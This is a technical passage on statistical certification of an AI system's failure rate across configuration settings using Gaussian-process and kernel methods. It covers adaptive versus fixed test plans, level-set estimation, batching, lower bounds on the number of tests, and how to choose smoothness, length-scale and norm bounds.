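Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021) asked in *Open Problem* how narrow an adaptive interval can be, and in particular whether a power of log n could replace the √γₙ term. Tor Lattimore showed in 2023 that it could not when results arrive continuously, but the ordinary version with separate tests remained open. In November 2026, Hu and Simchi-Levi settled that version in the worst case over kernels by constructing an example in which any narrower interval fails.

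Their configuration space has two coordinates, a between −1 and 1 and b between 0 and 2π. The kernel is the sum

k((a, b), (a′, b′)) = aa′ + Σ αₗ cos(l(b − b′)),

where l runs over the positive whole numbers and the weights αₗ are proportional to l^(−2s) for some s above 1/2. Functions in its space consist of a straight-line trend in a and a periodic pattern in b. The true function is just the trend f = −Ba, and the noise is Gaussian. The test plan works as follows:

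1. The b values are fixed in advance. The plan goes through about n/20 evenly spaced values in the same order 20 times, and uses b = 0 for any tests left over.
2. After each test, the plan adds Ba to the result. Since f = −Ba, this leaves exactly the noise.
3. Before each test, the plan takes a weighted sum of all the earlier noise and moves a away from zero by a small multiple of it.

The shifts in a are therefore correlated with the noise, so the model fits part of the noise as a trend in a. Because nearly all the tests have values of a close to zero, a small error in the fitted trend there becomes a large error at (1, 0).

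Hu and Simchi-Levi prove that, for large enough n, the error at (1, 0) is at least a constant times (B + (R/λ)√γₙ)σₙ with probability at least 6/11. For this kernel, γₙ grows as n^(1/(2s)), faster than any power of log n. If an interval μₙ ± ρσₙ is valid for every adaptive plan, ρ must therefore be at least a constant times B + (R/λ)√γₙ. The standard interval's ρ matches this bound up to a constant factor. Calculating ρ from the data does not help, because any valid method must give a value at least this large in a substantial share of cases.

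The example is a deliberate worst case, since a real evaluator does not know f in advance and so cannot extract the noise from each result. The constants in the proof are also so small that, with s = 1, B = 1, λ = 1 and R = 1/2, it guarantees an error beyond the fixed-design limit only after about 10¹⁴ tests. The proof therefore rules out a general theorem with a narrower interval, but does not show that ordinary adaptive plans produce such errors at realistic numbers of tests.

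The construction also depends on the separate trend term aa′, which the Matérn and squared-exponential kernels do not have. It is still unknown whether these kernels need the √γₙ term. For now, an evaluator who wants a guarantee for an adaptive plan with either kernel has to use the wide interval or avoid the problem another way.

### Sorting settings by level-set estimation

Level-set estimation tells the evaluator where to test next. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, developed a method for monitoring algae in lakes that sorts a finite list of points into those above h and those below it. Applied to failure rates, it repeats these steps:

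1. Compute an interval for f(x) at every undecided setting, and keep only the part that overlaps with the earlier intervals for that setting.
2. Label a setting "above" if the lower end of its interval is greater than h − ε, and "below" if the upper end is at most h + ε. Labels are final.
3. Test the undecided setting with the greatest ambiguity, which is the distance from h to the nearer end of its interval.
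4. Stop when no setting is undecided.

If h is 10%, a setting with an interval from 2% to 30% has an ambiguity of 8 percentage points, and one with an interval from 9% to 60% has an ambiguity of 1 point. The method tests the first setting, even though its interval is narrower, because the second is almost certainly above h already.

The tolerance in step 2 is too loose for a safety certificate, because a setting labelled "below" may have a failure rate as high as h + ε. An evaluator can fix this by running the method with h − ε in place of h. Every setting labelled "below" then has an upper limit of at most h.

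*Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) labels a setting only when its whole interval lies on one side of the threshold h, and leaves settings within ε/2 of h undecided. It also lets tests differ in cost and favours cheap ones. This would suit the document assistant, because a run with a nearly full context window costs more than one with a short input.

In both papers, the number of tests that suffices is of order

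β_N γ_N / ε², up to logarithmic factors,

where β_N is itself a logarithm of the number of settings, the number of tests and 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every label is then correct to within the stated tolerance. This is the same order as for maximum variance reduction with a fixed list, so the theorems do not promise that adapting saves any tests.

They also avoid the √γₙ term only because they assume that f is a random draw from a known Gaussian process, with Gaussian noise. Under that assumption, the posterior is correct however the evaluator chose the points. For a fixed f with norm at most B, the method needs the wide interval, and the number of tests required rises to order γ_N²/ε². With a Matérn kernel and d at or above 2ν, even unlimited testing may then not guarantee a small ε.

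Two later methods work on continuous spaces without a fixed grid. In *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation*, Shekhar and Javidi (2019) divide the space into cells and split a cell only when noise at its centre contributes less uncertainty than the variation of f inside it. Cells where f is far from the threshold h stay large, so the error depends on the dimension of the region where f is close to h rather than that of the whole space. If f crosses h cleanly along a curve in the unit square, that region is effectively one-dimensional. For ν above 1, the error then shrinks as n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/4) if f stays close to h everywhere.

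*Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives testing machine-learning models as an application, such as finding the brightness levels at which an image classifier stays accurate enough. The method tests where the posterior standard deviation is largest relative to the distance between the predicted value and h. Its guarantee covers each setting separately. At 95% confidence, it allows wrong labels at 5% of settings on average, so it cannot support the claim about every setting.

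In experiments, adaptive methods do better than the theorems guarantee. Bogunovic and colleagues used chlorophyll data from Lake Zürich on a 50 × 50 grid and found that three adaptive methods all classified the grid more accurately than testing wherever the variance was largest. Unlike pass/fail tests, these readings had no noise. They also replaced the multiplier from their theory with a smaller one because they considered it too conservative. Mason and colleagues did the same in their comparison, setting the multiplier to 3. An evaluator who copies these choices may get a good map of the failure region, but the theorem needed to certify that map no longer applies.

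### Testing in batches

Li and Scarlett (2021), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, show how to adapt and still use the narrow fixed-design interval. They designed their method to find a maximum, but it needs only one change for certification:

1. Choose a batch of test points among the remaining settings, always adding the one with the largest posterior variance. Ignore all earlier batches when computing the variance.
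2. Run the whole batch.
3. Compute μ and σ from this batch alone.
4. Remove every setting whose upper limit is below h, and start again with the rest.

In step 4, Li and Scarlett instead remove settings whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit, since those cannot be the maximum. The interval is valid under either rule. Earlier results determine which settings remain, but the noise in the new batch is independent of those results, and the new interval uses none of them. The test points within a batch can therefore be treated as fixed in advance. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) replaces δ with δ/(GK), where G is the number of settings and K is the number of batches, so that all the intervals hold simultaneously.

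Li and Scarlett set each batch size to the square root of the product of the total budget and the previous batch size, starting from a notional batch size of one. A budget of 630,000 tests gives batches of 794, 22,366, about 119,000 and about 273,000, with a fifth batch for the remaining 215,000 or so. The number of batches grows only as log log N, so the correction is small. In the worked example, five batches raise the multiplier from 3.47 to 3.63, while the adaptive interval has a multiplier of 5.92.

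The drawback is that each batch discards the results of all earlier ones. This wastes little data if the batches grow quickly, because the early batches are then a small part of the budget.

An evaluator who wants to adapt after every test can instead run the system twice at each chosen setting, with a fresh task each time, and use only the first result to decide where to test next and when to stop. The second result stays sealed until the end. Its noise has no influence on the plan, so the fixed-design interval applies to the sealed results. Only half the tests count towards the certificate, which makes the interval about 1.28 times as wide in the worked example, still better than 1.7. Hu and Simchi-Levi cite a related 2026 method by Shion Takeno, Shogo Iwazaki and Ichiro Takeuchi, which splits each result in two by data thinning but requires Gaussian noise.

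### When adapting pays

The saving depends on how much the settings differ in their distance from the threshold. Mason and colleagues also test in phases, halving the target error each time and choosing a new allocation of tests for the settings still undecided. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound on the number of tests is at most γ_N divided by the square of the smallest distance between f and the threshold. It can be much smaller, and the two match only if every setting is equally far from the threshold. In their illustration on a 30 × 30 grid, they spread tests over most of the grid in the first phase and tested only the points closest to the threshold in the last phases.

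Take the running example with ν = 5/2, ℓ = 0.2 and a threshold of h = 30%. A single fixed list needs about 2.4 million tests for a half-width of 0.05 at 10,000 grid points. Suppose the evaluator instead starts with a coarse batch that has a half-width of 0.1, which takes about 360,000 tests. As long as the intervals hold, no upper limit is more than 0.2 above the true failure rate, so this batch clears every setting with a failure rate below 10%. A second batch then covers the remaining settings with a half-width of 0.05. The total depends on how much of the square is left:

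| Share of the square left after the coarse batch | Total tests |
|---|---|
| 10% | 620,000 |
| 50% | 1.6 million |
| 100% | 2.9 million |

These figures exclude the extra tests needed near the edges of the remaining region. Adapting saves tests here if the coarse batch clears more than about a fifth of the square.

Adapting can save far fewer tests when the threshold is low, because a failure rate cannot be below zero and so no safe setting is further than h from the threshold. A setting that never fails still needs a half-width below h/2 before its upper limit is sure to fall below h, while the worst setting needs ε/2. Adapting can therefore reduce the number of tests for a successful certificate by a factor of at most about (h/ε)^(2 + d/ν). In the running example, this factor is 22 for h = 30% and ε = 10%, but only 7 for h = 1% and ε = 0.5%. The potential saving is larger if the system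 is unsafe, because a coarse batch is enough to show that a setting with a 55% failure rate is above a 30% threshold, and the evaluator can then stop.

Adaptive plans also depend more heavily on the kernel and prior mean, because a wrong model affects where the evaluator tests as well as the width of the intervals. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes*, describe an extreme case where the model places every point on the desired side of the threshold before any test. A method that only tries to enlarge the desired region can then keep testing the same few points. The optimistic prior mean of zero creates this situation for failure rates. Zanette and colleagues add a bonus for points with a large posterior variance, so that the method eventually tests everywhere, but their guarantee does not bound the number of tests this takes.

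## The number of evaluations that no method can avoid

An upper bound on γₙ gives a number of evaluations that is enough for one method. Fewer might also be enough, because the bound could be loose or another method could be better. Proving that every method needs at least a certain number of evaluations takes a separate argument.

An unsafe system can match a safe one everywhere except in a small region. If the evaluator rarely tests that region, the two systems produce nearly the same results, so any method that certifies the safe one will usually certify the unsafe one too. The evaluator therefore has to test every place where such a region could be, and the norm bound B determines how many places there are.

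### Hidden bumps

Suppose a system has a failure rate f₀ equal to h − ε at every setting. This system is safe, and a useful method should certify it with probability at least 1 − δ. Now add to f₀ a smooth bump that equals ε at its centre, falls to zero at distance w and stays zero beyond it. The failure rate reaches h at the centre of the bump, so it is no longer below h everywhere, and the method may certify this second system with probability at most δ.

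A narrow bump is rough, so it has a large norm. For whole-number values of ν + d/2, the largest part of the squared Matérn norm comes from the derivatives of that order. Each derivative multiplies the size of the bump by about 1/w, so these have a size of about ε·w^(−(ν+d/2)). They differ from zero only inside the bump, whose volume is about w^d. The squared norm is therefore about

(ε·w^(−(ν+d/2)))² · w^d = ε²·w^(−2ν),

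and the norm is of order ε·w^(−ν). A calculation with Fourier transforms gives the same result for every ν. Halving the width of a bump multiplies its norm by 2^ν, or about 5.7 for ν = 5/2.

The total norm has to stay within B, so the narrowest bump the assumption allows has a width of order (ε/B)^(1/ν). With ε = 0.05, B = 1, ν = 5/2 and the constant set to one, this is 0.30. About (1/w)^d bumps of width w fit side by side in the configuration space, so there are about

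(B/ε)^(d/ν)

places where one could be.

The next step is to count the tests that each place needs. The relevant quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one test provides, on average, for telling two systems apart. Outside the bump it is zero, because the systems behave identically there. Inside the bump, if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation R, it is at most ε²/(2R²). A method that meets both requirements above must satisfy

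(expected number of tests inside the bump) × ε²/(2R²) ≥ log(1/(2.4δ))

when f₀ is the true failure rate. The reason is that turning results into a verdict cannot create evidence. If the verdict nearly always differs between the two systems, the results must contain enough evidence to separate them.

Each bump therefore needs at least 2(R/ε)² log(1/(2.4δ)) tests, which is 424 for R = 1/2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The bumps don't overlap, so no test counts towards two of them. Multiplying by the number of bumps gives a minimum of order

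(R/ε)² · (B/ε)^(d/ν) · log(1/δ).

The minimum holds even if the evaluator chooses test points as results arrive and decides when to stop, but it then applies to the expected number of tests on the safe system. Testing on the unsafe system may end much earlier if the evaluator happens to find the bump.

Only the factor (R/ε)² log(1/δ) comes from noise. With exact readings, one test per bump could be enough, but the evaluator would still need to test every bump. *The sample complexity of level set approximation* (2020) proves this for functions whose gradients cannot change too abruptly. If every reading is zero, a deterministic method can establish that the function is close to zero everywhere only if it has taken at least one reading inside each possible bump.

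### Comparison with the sufficient number

For Matérn kernels, maximum variance reduction needs at most on the order of (1/ε)^(2+d/ν) evaluations, times a power of log(1/ε). The bump argument gives a lower bound with the same power of 1/ε, so every method needs more evaluations as the margin shrinks. In the worst case over all functions with norm at most B, adaptive testing can therefore improve on a fixed list by at most a logarithmic factor, apart from constants.

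The squared-exponential kernel needs a different bump, because a function that is exactly zero beyond some distance has infinite norm under that kernel. *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) uses a function whose Fourier transform is zero beyond some frequency. Its tails shrink faster than any power of the distance but never quite vanish, so a test in one place provides a little evidence about every bump. The proof shows that this evidence, summed over all the bumps, is at most a constant times the nearest bump's contribution.

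The norm of such a bump grows exponentially in (ℓ/w)², so the narrowest one allowed has a width of order ℓ/√(log(B/ε)). Halving ε from 0.05 to 0.025 makes it only about 10% narrower. The number of bumps is of order (log(B/ε))^(d/2), and the minimum number of tests is of order

(R/ε)² · (log(B/ε))^(d/2).

For the squared-exponential kernel, the sufficient number of evaluations contains the factor (log(1/ε))^(d + 2) / (log log(1/ε))^d. In ten dimensions, the power of log(1/ε) is 5 in the minimum number and 12 in the sufficient number, so the two numbers of evaluations are much further apart than for Matérn kernels.

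### From finding a maximum to certifying a limit

Scarlett and colleagues proved the first such bounds for noisy tests, but for optimisation rather than certification. An optimiser has to return a setting whose value is within ε of the highest. They considered a family of functions, each with one bump of height 2ε in a different place, arranged so that no setting is good enough for more than one function. Returning a good setting therefore identifies the true function, which an optimiser cannot do with too few tests.

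Cai and Scarlett (2021), in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, simplified the earlier proof and added the factor log(1/δ). The evidence inequality above is their version of a lemma about choosing among finitely many options. They compare a function that has one bump with the same function plus a second, taller bump elsewhere, because an optimiser must give different answers for the two.

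A certifier only has to answer yes or no, without locating anything. The lemma still applies, because it covers any event that is likely under one function and unlikely under another, including the event that the certifier issues a certificate. The relevant comparison is then between a function with no bump and a function with one bump. Cai and Scarlett's two functions differ by up to 4ε, which gives a minimum of (R²/(8ε²)) log(1/(2.4δ)) tests per bump. The certifier has to detect a difference of only ε, so its minimum per bump is 16 times as large.

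Knowing the worst setting and its failure rate in advance doesn't remove the need for these tests. *Simultaneous Near-Optimal Region Identification in Continuous Simulation Optimization* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find all settings whose value is within some tolerance of the best. Its example is a call centre that wants the cheapest staffing plan among those with acceptable service. For failure rates, the "best" value is the highest rate, so the task is to map the region around the worst setting. If the map has to be correct to within ε for every tolerance in a range, then even with this knowledge the number of tests is again of order (1/ε)^(2+d/ν), times a factor for the size of the region.

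For a single threshold fixed in advance, Zheng and colleagues prove a smaller minimum, of order (1/ε)^(2+(d−1)/ν). Their functions have a limited number of peaks and cross the threshold along a boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the space, so bumps can hide only along that boundary. The system f₀ above is harder to certify because its failure rate is within ε of h at every setting. With ν = 3/2 and d = 2, halving ε multiplies the number of tests by 10 if f is close to h everywhere, and by 6.3 if f is close to h only along a curve. (The theorems require peaks that are flat enough for the given ν. Peaks shaped like a parabola qualify for ν = 3/2 but not for ν = 5/2.)

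### The minimum by dimension

The next table shows how (R/ε)²(B/ε)^(d/ν) grows with the number of settings, for R = 1/2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05. The values omit all constants and the factor log(1/δ), so they show only the scaling.

| Dimension d | Bumps, ν = 5/2 | Tests, ν = 5/2 | Tests, ν = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 1,100 | 5,400 |
| 5 | 400 | 40,000 | 2.2 million |
| 10 | 160,000 | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 4.7 × 10¹⁰ |
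| 16 | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10¹⁵ |

Every additional setting multiplies the number of tests by (B/ε)^(1/ν), which is 3.3 for ν = 5/2 and 7.4 for ν = 3/2.

To find out how much the constants matter, we can compute the norm of a specific bump. Take the running example with ν = 5/2, ℓ = 0.2, h = 30% and ε = 5%, and set the prior mean to 25%, so that B = 1 limits only how far f departs from 25%. Let the bump be

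ε(1 − t²/w²)^(3+d/2),

where t is the distance from its centre, for t below w and zero otherwise. In two dimensions, a bump with w = 0.1 has a norm of 0.79, which is within the budget. A 6 × 6 grid of such bumps fits in the unit square without overlap, if those at the edges extend beyond it. (Scarlett and colleagues note that cutting a function off at the edge of the space cannot increase its norm.) Telling a failure rate of 25% from one of 30% at 95% confidence takes at least 344 pass/fail tests, so the 36 bumps together need about 12,000.

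| Dimension d | Bumps along each side | Bumps in total | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,024 | 350,000 |
| 10 | 3 | 59,049 | 20 million |
| 16 | 3 | 43 million | 15 billion |

These are rigorous lower bounds for the example, and a better arrangement of bumps could only raise them. In two and five dimensions the bounds are about ten times as high as the scaling values, and in ten and sixteen dimensions they happen to be close to the scaling values.

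For this kernel in two dimensions, the smallest sufficient number of tests computed so far is 1.15 million for a half-width of 0.05. A margin of 0.05 requires a half-width of 0.025, which raises the number to about 8 million. The example therefore needs between 12,000 and about 8 million tests. The two bounds scale the same way with ε, but their constants make the upper bound more than 600 times the lower one.

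The tables hold B at 1 while d increases, which makes the assumption stricter in higher dimensions. With a prior mean of zero and ℓ = 0.2, a constant failure rate of 25% has a norm of at least 0.6 in two dimensions, 1.8 in five and 8 in ten. Keeping B = 1 in ten dimensions therefore rules out even this constant function. Raising B enough to include it also includes functions with narrower bumps. For ν = 5/2 in ten dimensions, increasing B from 1 to 8 multiplies the scaling value by 8⁴, or about 4,100.

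All these minimums are for the worst function the norm bound allows. Scarlett and colleagues point out that a function drawn from a Gaussian process is extremely unlikely to be flat with a single bump, and expect that the number of tests needed for such functions may be much smaller. An evaluator who uses a smaller number for this reason must justify assuming that the failure rate behaves like such a random draw.

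### When failures are rare

The factor (R/ε)² with R = 1/2 describes failure rates near 50%. Many certificates concern systems that almost never fail, where the noise is much lower. Suppose the system never fails, so f₀ = 0 everywhere, and the limit is h = 1%. The margin ε is then also 1%, and a bump raises the failure rate from zero to 1% at its centre.

In this case, every test passes on the safe system, and we assume that the evaluator always issues a certificate when no test fails. If all the tests inside a bump also pass on the system with that bump, the evaluator sees the same results, chooses the same test points and issues the same certificate. The zero-failure rule therefore applies to each bump separately, so each one needs 299 tests.

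Bumps of height 0.01 can be narrower than bumps of height 0.05, so more of them fit. With B = 1 and ν = 5/2, the number that fit is of order 100^(d/2.5). The table gives this scaling, rounded to 300 tests per bump. It also gives the minimum for ℓ = 0.2 with the same kind of bump as before.

| Dimension d | Bumps, scaling only | Tests, scaling only | Minimum number of tests, ℓ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
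| 2 | 40 | 12,000 | 36,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 3 million | 9.8 million |
| 10 | 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10¹² | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 4.6 × 10¹³ |

The document assistant has two settings, so certifying that its failure rate is at most 1% at every combination of them takes at least 36,000 tests with no failures, compared with 299 to certify that its average failure rate is below 1%.

Low noise reduces the minimum. Each bump needs 299 tests, compared with about 10,600 if the noise were R = 1/2. The kernel interval for fixed test points doesn't benefit from this, because it allows for R = 1/2 everywhere. In two dimensions it would need a half-width of 0.005 and roughly 700 million tests, about 20,000 times the minimum. Methods that use the actual noise level could therefore need far fewer tests when failures are rare.

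### Information gain and cumulative regret

The bump argument depends on knowing the norm of a bump, which varies from kernel to kernel. In October 2026, Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, proved a bound that uses only the information gain. It covers every continuous, non-constant kernel on a closed and bounded configuration space, and it concerns cumulative regret: in a search for the worst failure, the total gap over T tests between the highest failure rate and the rates at the tested settings. For any search method, some function with norm at most B makes the expected regret at least of order

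√(Tγ_T / log T).

The best general methods have regret of order √(Tγ_T), up to logarithmic factors, so the information gain determines the optimal regret almost exactly. Ma and Scarlett show that the division by log T in the lower bound is unavoidable in general, because with a fixed, finite list of settings, γ_T grows as log T while the best possible regret grows only as √T. They remove the logarithm for kernels whose information gain grows as a power of T, including all Matérn kernels. For the squared-exponential kernel, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of √(log T).

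Cumulative regret depends on where the evaluator tests, not on what the evaluator knows at the end, so a bound on regret is not by itself a bound on certification. Maximum variance reduction has close to the best possible accuracy over the whole space, but Vakili and colleagues note that its cumulative regret grows in proportion to the number of tests, because it keeps testing settings far from the maximum. Conversely, an evaluator who already knows the worst setting can test it every time, with zero regret, and learn nothing about the others. Zheng and colleagues prove that mapping a region makes some regret unavoidable, because the evaluator has to test settings near its boundary even when they clearly aren't the worst.

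The regret bound implies a lower bound on the number of tests needed for certification, but a weak one. Suppose N tests are enough to estimate f to within ε everywhere. A searcher could run those N tests and then test the setting with the highest estimate for the remaining T − N. The regret is at most 1 for each of the first N tests and at most 2ε for each later one, so the total is at most N + 2εT. By the regret bound, this must be at least of order √(Tγ_T / log T). Choosing T to give the strongest limit shows that N is at least of order γ_T/ε, up to logarithms. This is smaller by a factor of 1/ε than the sufficient number, which is of order γ_N/ε².

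The functions inside Ma and Scarlett's proof are more useful to a certifier than the theorem itself. The proof starts from the distribution of test points that yields the most information, and builds one function for each point in it. Each function has its peak at its own point, with a height of

¼ σ √(d_T/T),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d_T is the effective dimension of that distribution of test points. The functions overlap, but if one of them is drawn at random, its average squared value at any setting is at most σ²/(16T). Over T tests, the total divergence from a function that is zero everywhere is then at most 1/32, wherever the tests are.

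With so little evidence, the probability of issuing a certificate can differ by at most 1/8 between the zero function and the randomly drawn one. A method that certifies the first with probability 95% will therefore certify the second with probability at least 82.5%, although its peak is too high. Adding h − ε to all the functions turns this into a statement about failure rates. To rule out peaks of height ε, with Gaussian noise, the number of tests N must be at least

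σ² d_N / (16ε²).

This lower bound has the same form as the sufficient number, with the effective dimension d_N in place of γ_N. For Matérn kernels, it gives the same power of 1/ε as the bump argument. For the squared-exponential kernel, it is stronger than the bump argument, because d_N is at least of order (log N / log log N)^d, while the number of separate bumps grows only as (log(1/ε))^(d/2). With this bound, the necessary and sufficient numbers for the squared-exponential kernel differ by a factor of about (log(1/ε))².

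The constants are weak, however. In the running example with ν = 5/2, ε = 0.05 and σ = 1/2, the formula rules out only plans with fewer than about 300 tests, while the argument using separate bumps rules out all plans with fewer than 12,000.

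## Setting the smoothness, length-scale, norm bound and dimension

The evaluator has to choose ν, ℓ, B, the coordinates of the configuration space and a noise model before any of these formulas gives a number of tests. An overly cautious choice requires extra tests, but one that rules out the true failure rate can produce a false certificate even if every calculation is correct.

### Smoothness

Most evaluators choose ν from 1/2, 3/2 and 5/2. Liu and Singh (2023), in *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits*, identify the Matérn function spaces with Sobolev spaces, a standard family ordered by smoothness. These spaces are nested, so a function that is smooth enough for ν = 5/2 is also smooth enough for 3/2 and 1/2. Choosing too small a ν is therefore safe, but it increases the number of evaluations needed.

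The table compares two settings. The last column gives the largest change in the failure rate that the norm bound allows when the input grows by 1% of the context window, with ℓ = 0.2 and B = 1.

| ν | Exponent 2 + d/ν | (1/ε)^(2 + d/ν) at ε = 0.05 | Largest change over a 1% step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/2 | 2.8 | 4,400 | 6.4 points |
| 3/2 | 3.3 | 22,000 | 8.4 points |
| 1/2 | 6 | 64 million | 31 points |

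Test results can show that f is rougher than the evaluator assumed, but they cannot confirm that it is as smooth as assumed. For example, adding a kink 0.1 percentage points high to a smooth failure rate gives a function with infinite norm under the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2. At a failure rate of 10%, an evaluator would need on the order of 100,000 runs near the kink to detect it.

The evaluator also cannot start with a cautious ν and then run fewer tests once the results look smooth. The hidden-bump argument applies even to a constant failure rate of h − ε, which is as smooth as a function can be. If the certificate must be valid for functions with ν = 1/2, the evaluator must rule out every narrow bump that ν = 1/2 allows, however smooth the results look.

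Liu and Singh prove a similar limit for cumulative regret. In one dimension, the best possible regret over T tests grows as T^0.58 for ν = 5/2 and T^0.75 for ν = 1/2, up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm that achieves the first rate must have regret of at least order T^0.81 on some function with ν = 1/2. They note that an optimiser judged only on its final choice can adapt to unknown smoothness without this loss. A certifier cannot adapt this way, because a certificate must also state how large the error might be.

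Liu and Singh cite theoretical results that connect very wide neural networks to Matérn kernels, with ν = 1/2 for the common ReLU activation function. But these results describe a network's output as a function of its input, not the failure rate of a deployed system as a function of temperature or context length.

Other kernels can imply equally strong assumptions. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (Lee and Javidi, 2025) calculates how fast the weights fall for six kernel families. The weights of the rational-quadratic kernel, a standard option in software, fall exponentially, so the kernel's information gain grows no faster than (log n)^(d+1). An evaluator who chooses this kernel as a compromise between Matérn and squared-exponential still assumes that fast ripples are almost absent. The weights of the γ-exponential kernel, exp(−r^γ), fall at the same rate as those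 of a Matérn kernel with ν = γ/2.

### Length-scale

The usual way to set ℓ is to choose the value that makes the observed results most probable under the Gaussian process model. When failures are rare, this method tends to choose a length-scale that is too long. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of that probability is

−½ yᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(I + K/λ²).

The second term is minus the information gain of the test plan. If every test passes, y = 0 and the first term vanishes, so the best-fitting length-scale is the one that minimizes the information gain. This length-scale is infinite, which means that all the tests measure the same number.

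A few failures barely change this. With λ² = 1/4, 100 tests yield 3.0 units of information if they all measure one number and 80 if they are unrelated, a difference of 77. Each failure can lower the first term by at most 2, so at least 39 tests would have to fail before a very short length-scale could fit as well as an infinite one. The fit therefore mostly reflects the absence of failures and is weak evidence of how abruptly they would begin.

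For a Matérn kernel with the norm bound B fixed, the number of tests grows as ℓ^(−d), where ℓ is the length-scale and d is the number of settings. Halving ℓ multiplies the number of tests by 4 for two settings and by about 1,000 for ten.

Changing ℓ also changes the norm of f. If the evaluator uses twice the correct length-scale, the norm can grow by a factor of up to 2^ν, which is about 5.7 for ν = 5/2. If the evaluator uses half the correct length-scale, the norm can grow by a factor of up to 2^(d/2), which is 2 when there are two settings (d = 2). In low dimensions, a short length-scale with a somewhat larger B is therefore safer.

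The squared-exponential kernel is more sensitive to errors in the length-scale. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that a function may belong to the kernel's space for one length-scale but not for another. For example, the bump exp(−r²/2) with ℓ = 0.2 has infinite norm under every squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale of 0.283 or more. Overestimating this bump's length-scale by about 41% therefore makes every finite B wrong.

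An evaluator can look for such errors by running the system many times at pairs of nearby settings. With ν = 5/2, ℓ = 0.2 and B = 1, the failure rates at two settings 1% of the context window apart cannot differ by more than 6.4 percentage points. If the gap between their confidence intervals is larger than that, at least one of the three values is wrong, though the test does not show which.

### The norm bound

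SafeOpt, the best-known method in safe Bayesian optimisation, searches for the highest-scoring input while testing only inputs whose lower limit is above a safety threshold. It relies on the same kind of interval that a certificate does, so guessing too low a value for B can make the interval too narrow and lead SafeOpt to test unsafe inputs.

Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a function with norm 10, using a squared-exponential kernel with the correct length-scale. They set δ = 0.01 for the runs that used the theoretical interval.

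| Multiplier in the interval | Runs that tested an unsafe input |
|---|---|
| Theoretical value with the true norm, 10 | 0 |
| Theoretical value with a guessed norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Constant value of 2, a common shortcut | 2,862 |

A huge B makes the intervals so wide that the method stops exploring, and a certifier using it would never issue a certificate. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a numerical upper bound. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of such methods in practice if that safety depends on a norm bound.

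Finite data give only a lower bound on the norm of f. If the readings are exact, that bound is the smallest norm of any function that matches them. The true norm could be far larger, because f could have a narrow bump between the readings that leaves them unchanged.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the full norm by extrapolation. They compute the smallest norm for increasingly dense sets of points, fit a curve to the results, and take the curve's limit as the spacing goes to zero. They also estimate an upper bound from how fast the changes in the computed norm shrink between successive sets. If f lies outside the space, the computed norms grow without limit, which shows that the kernel is wrong.

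Their method requires exact readings and a function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. Pass/fail results don't give exact readings of the failure rate. Suppose two settings are 1% of the context window apart, both have a failure rate of 10%, and the evaluator runs the system 100 times at each. The two averages will typically differ by about 4 percentage points by chance. Treating those averages as exact would imply a norm of at least 0.66 under the kernel above, even though the true failure rates are identical.

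*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) allows for noise. The method generates random functions that fit the data so far, computes their norms and uses one of the largest as B. With 93 random functions, we can be 95% confident that the second-largest norm has at least a 95% chance of matching or exceeding the true norm. This assumes that the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. A system with one narrow failure region could easily violate that assumption. The method also uses separate bounds for smaller regions, where the norm may be lower.

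Fiedler and colleagues instead remove B from the safety argument. Their method assumes a limit L on how much the function can change per unit of distance (a Lipschitz constant) and a limit on the size of the noise. The kernel model then only guides the search, so a wrong kernel cannot make the search unsafe.

Suppose that L = 1, so the document assistant's failure rate changes by at most 1 percentage point over a distance of 0.01 in the unit square. The evaluator runs the system 164 times at the centre of each cell in a 15 × 15 grid. If all 36,900 runs pass, the failure rate is below 5% at every centre with 95% confidence. No setting is more than 0.048 from a centre, so the failure rate is below 10% everywhere with the same confidence.

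People who know the system can discuss whether L = 1 is plausible far more easily than whether B = 1 is. The drawback is a larger exponent, with the number of tests growing as (1/ε)^(2+d), the same as for a Matérn kernel with ν = 1.

### Dimension and the representation of prompts

The certificate does not cover changes to settings that the evaluator holds fixed, such as the standing instructions. If a relevant setting changes and the evaluator doesn't record it, results from batches of runs at the same x will differ by more than pass/fail noise can explain.

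If each continuous setting has its own length-scale ℓ, the number of tests for a Matérn kernel is proportional to the product of all the 1/ℓ values. A setting that hardly affects the failure rate can have a long length-scale and add little to the total at realistic numbers of tests, although it still counts toward the dimension in the exponent.

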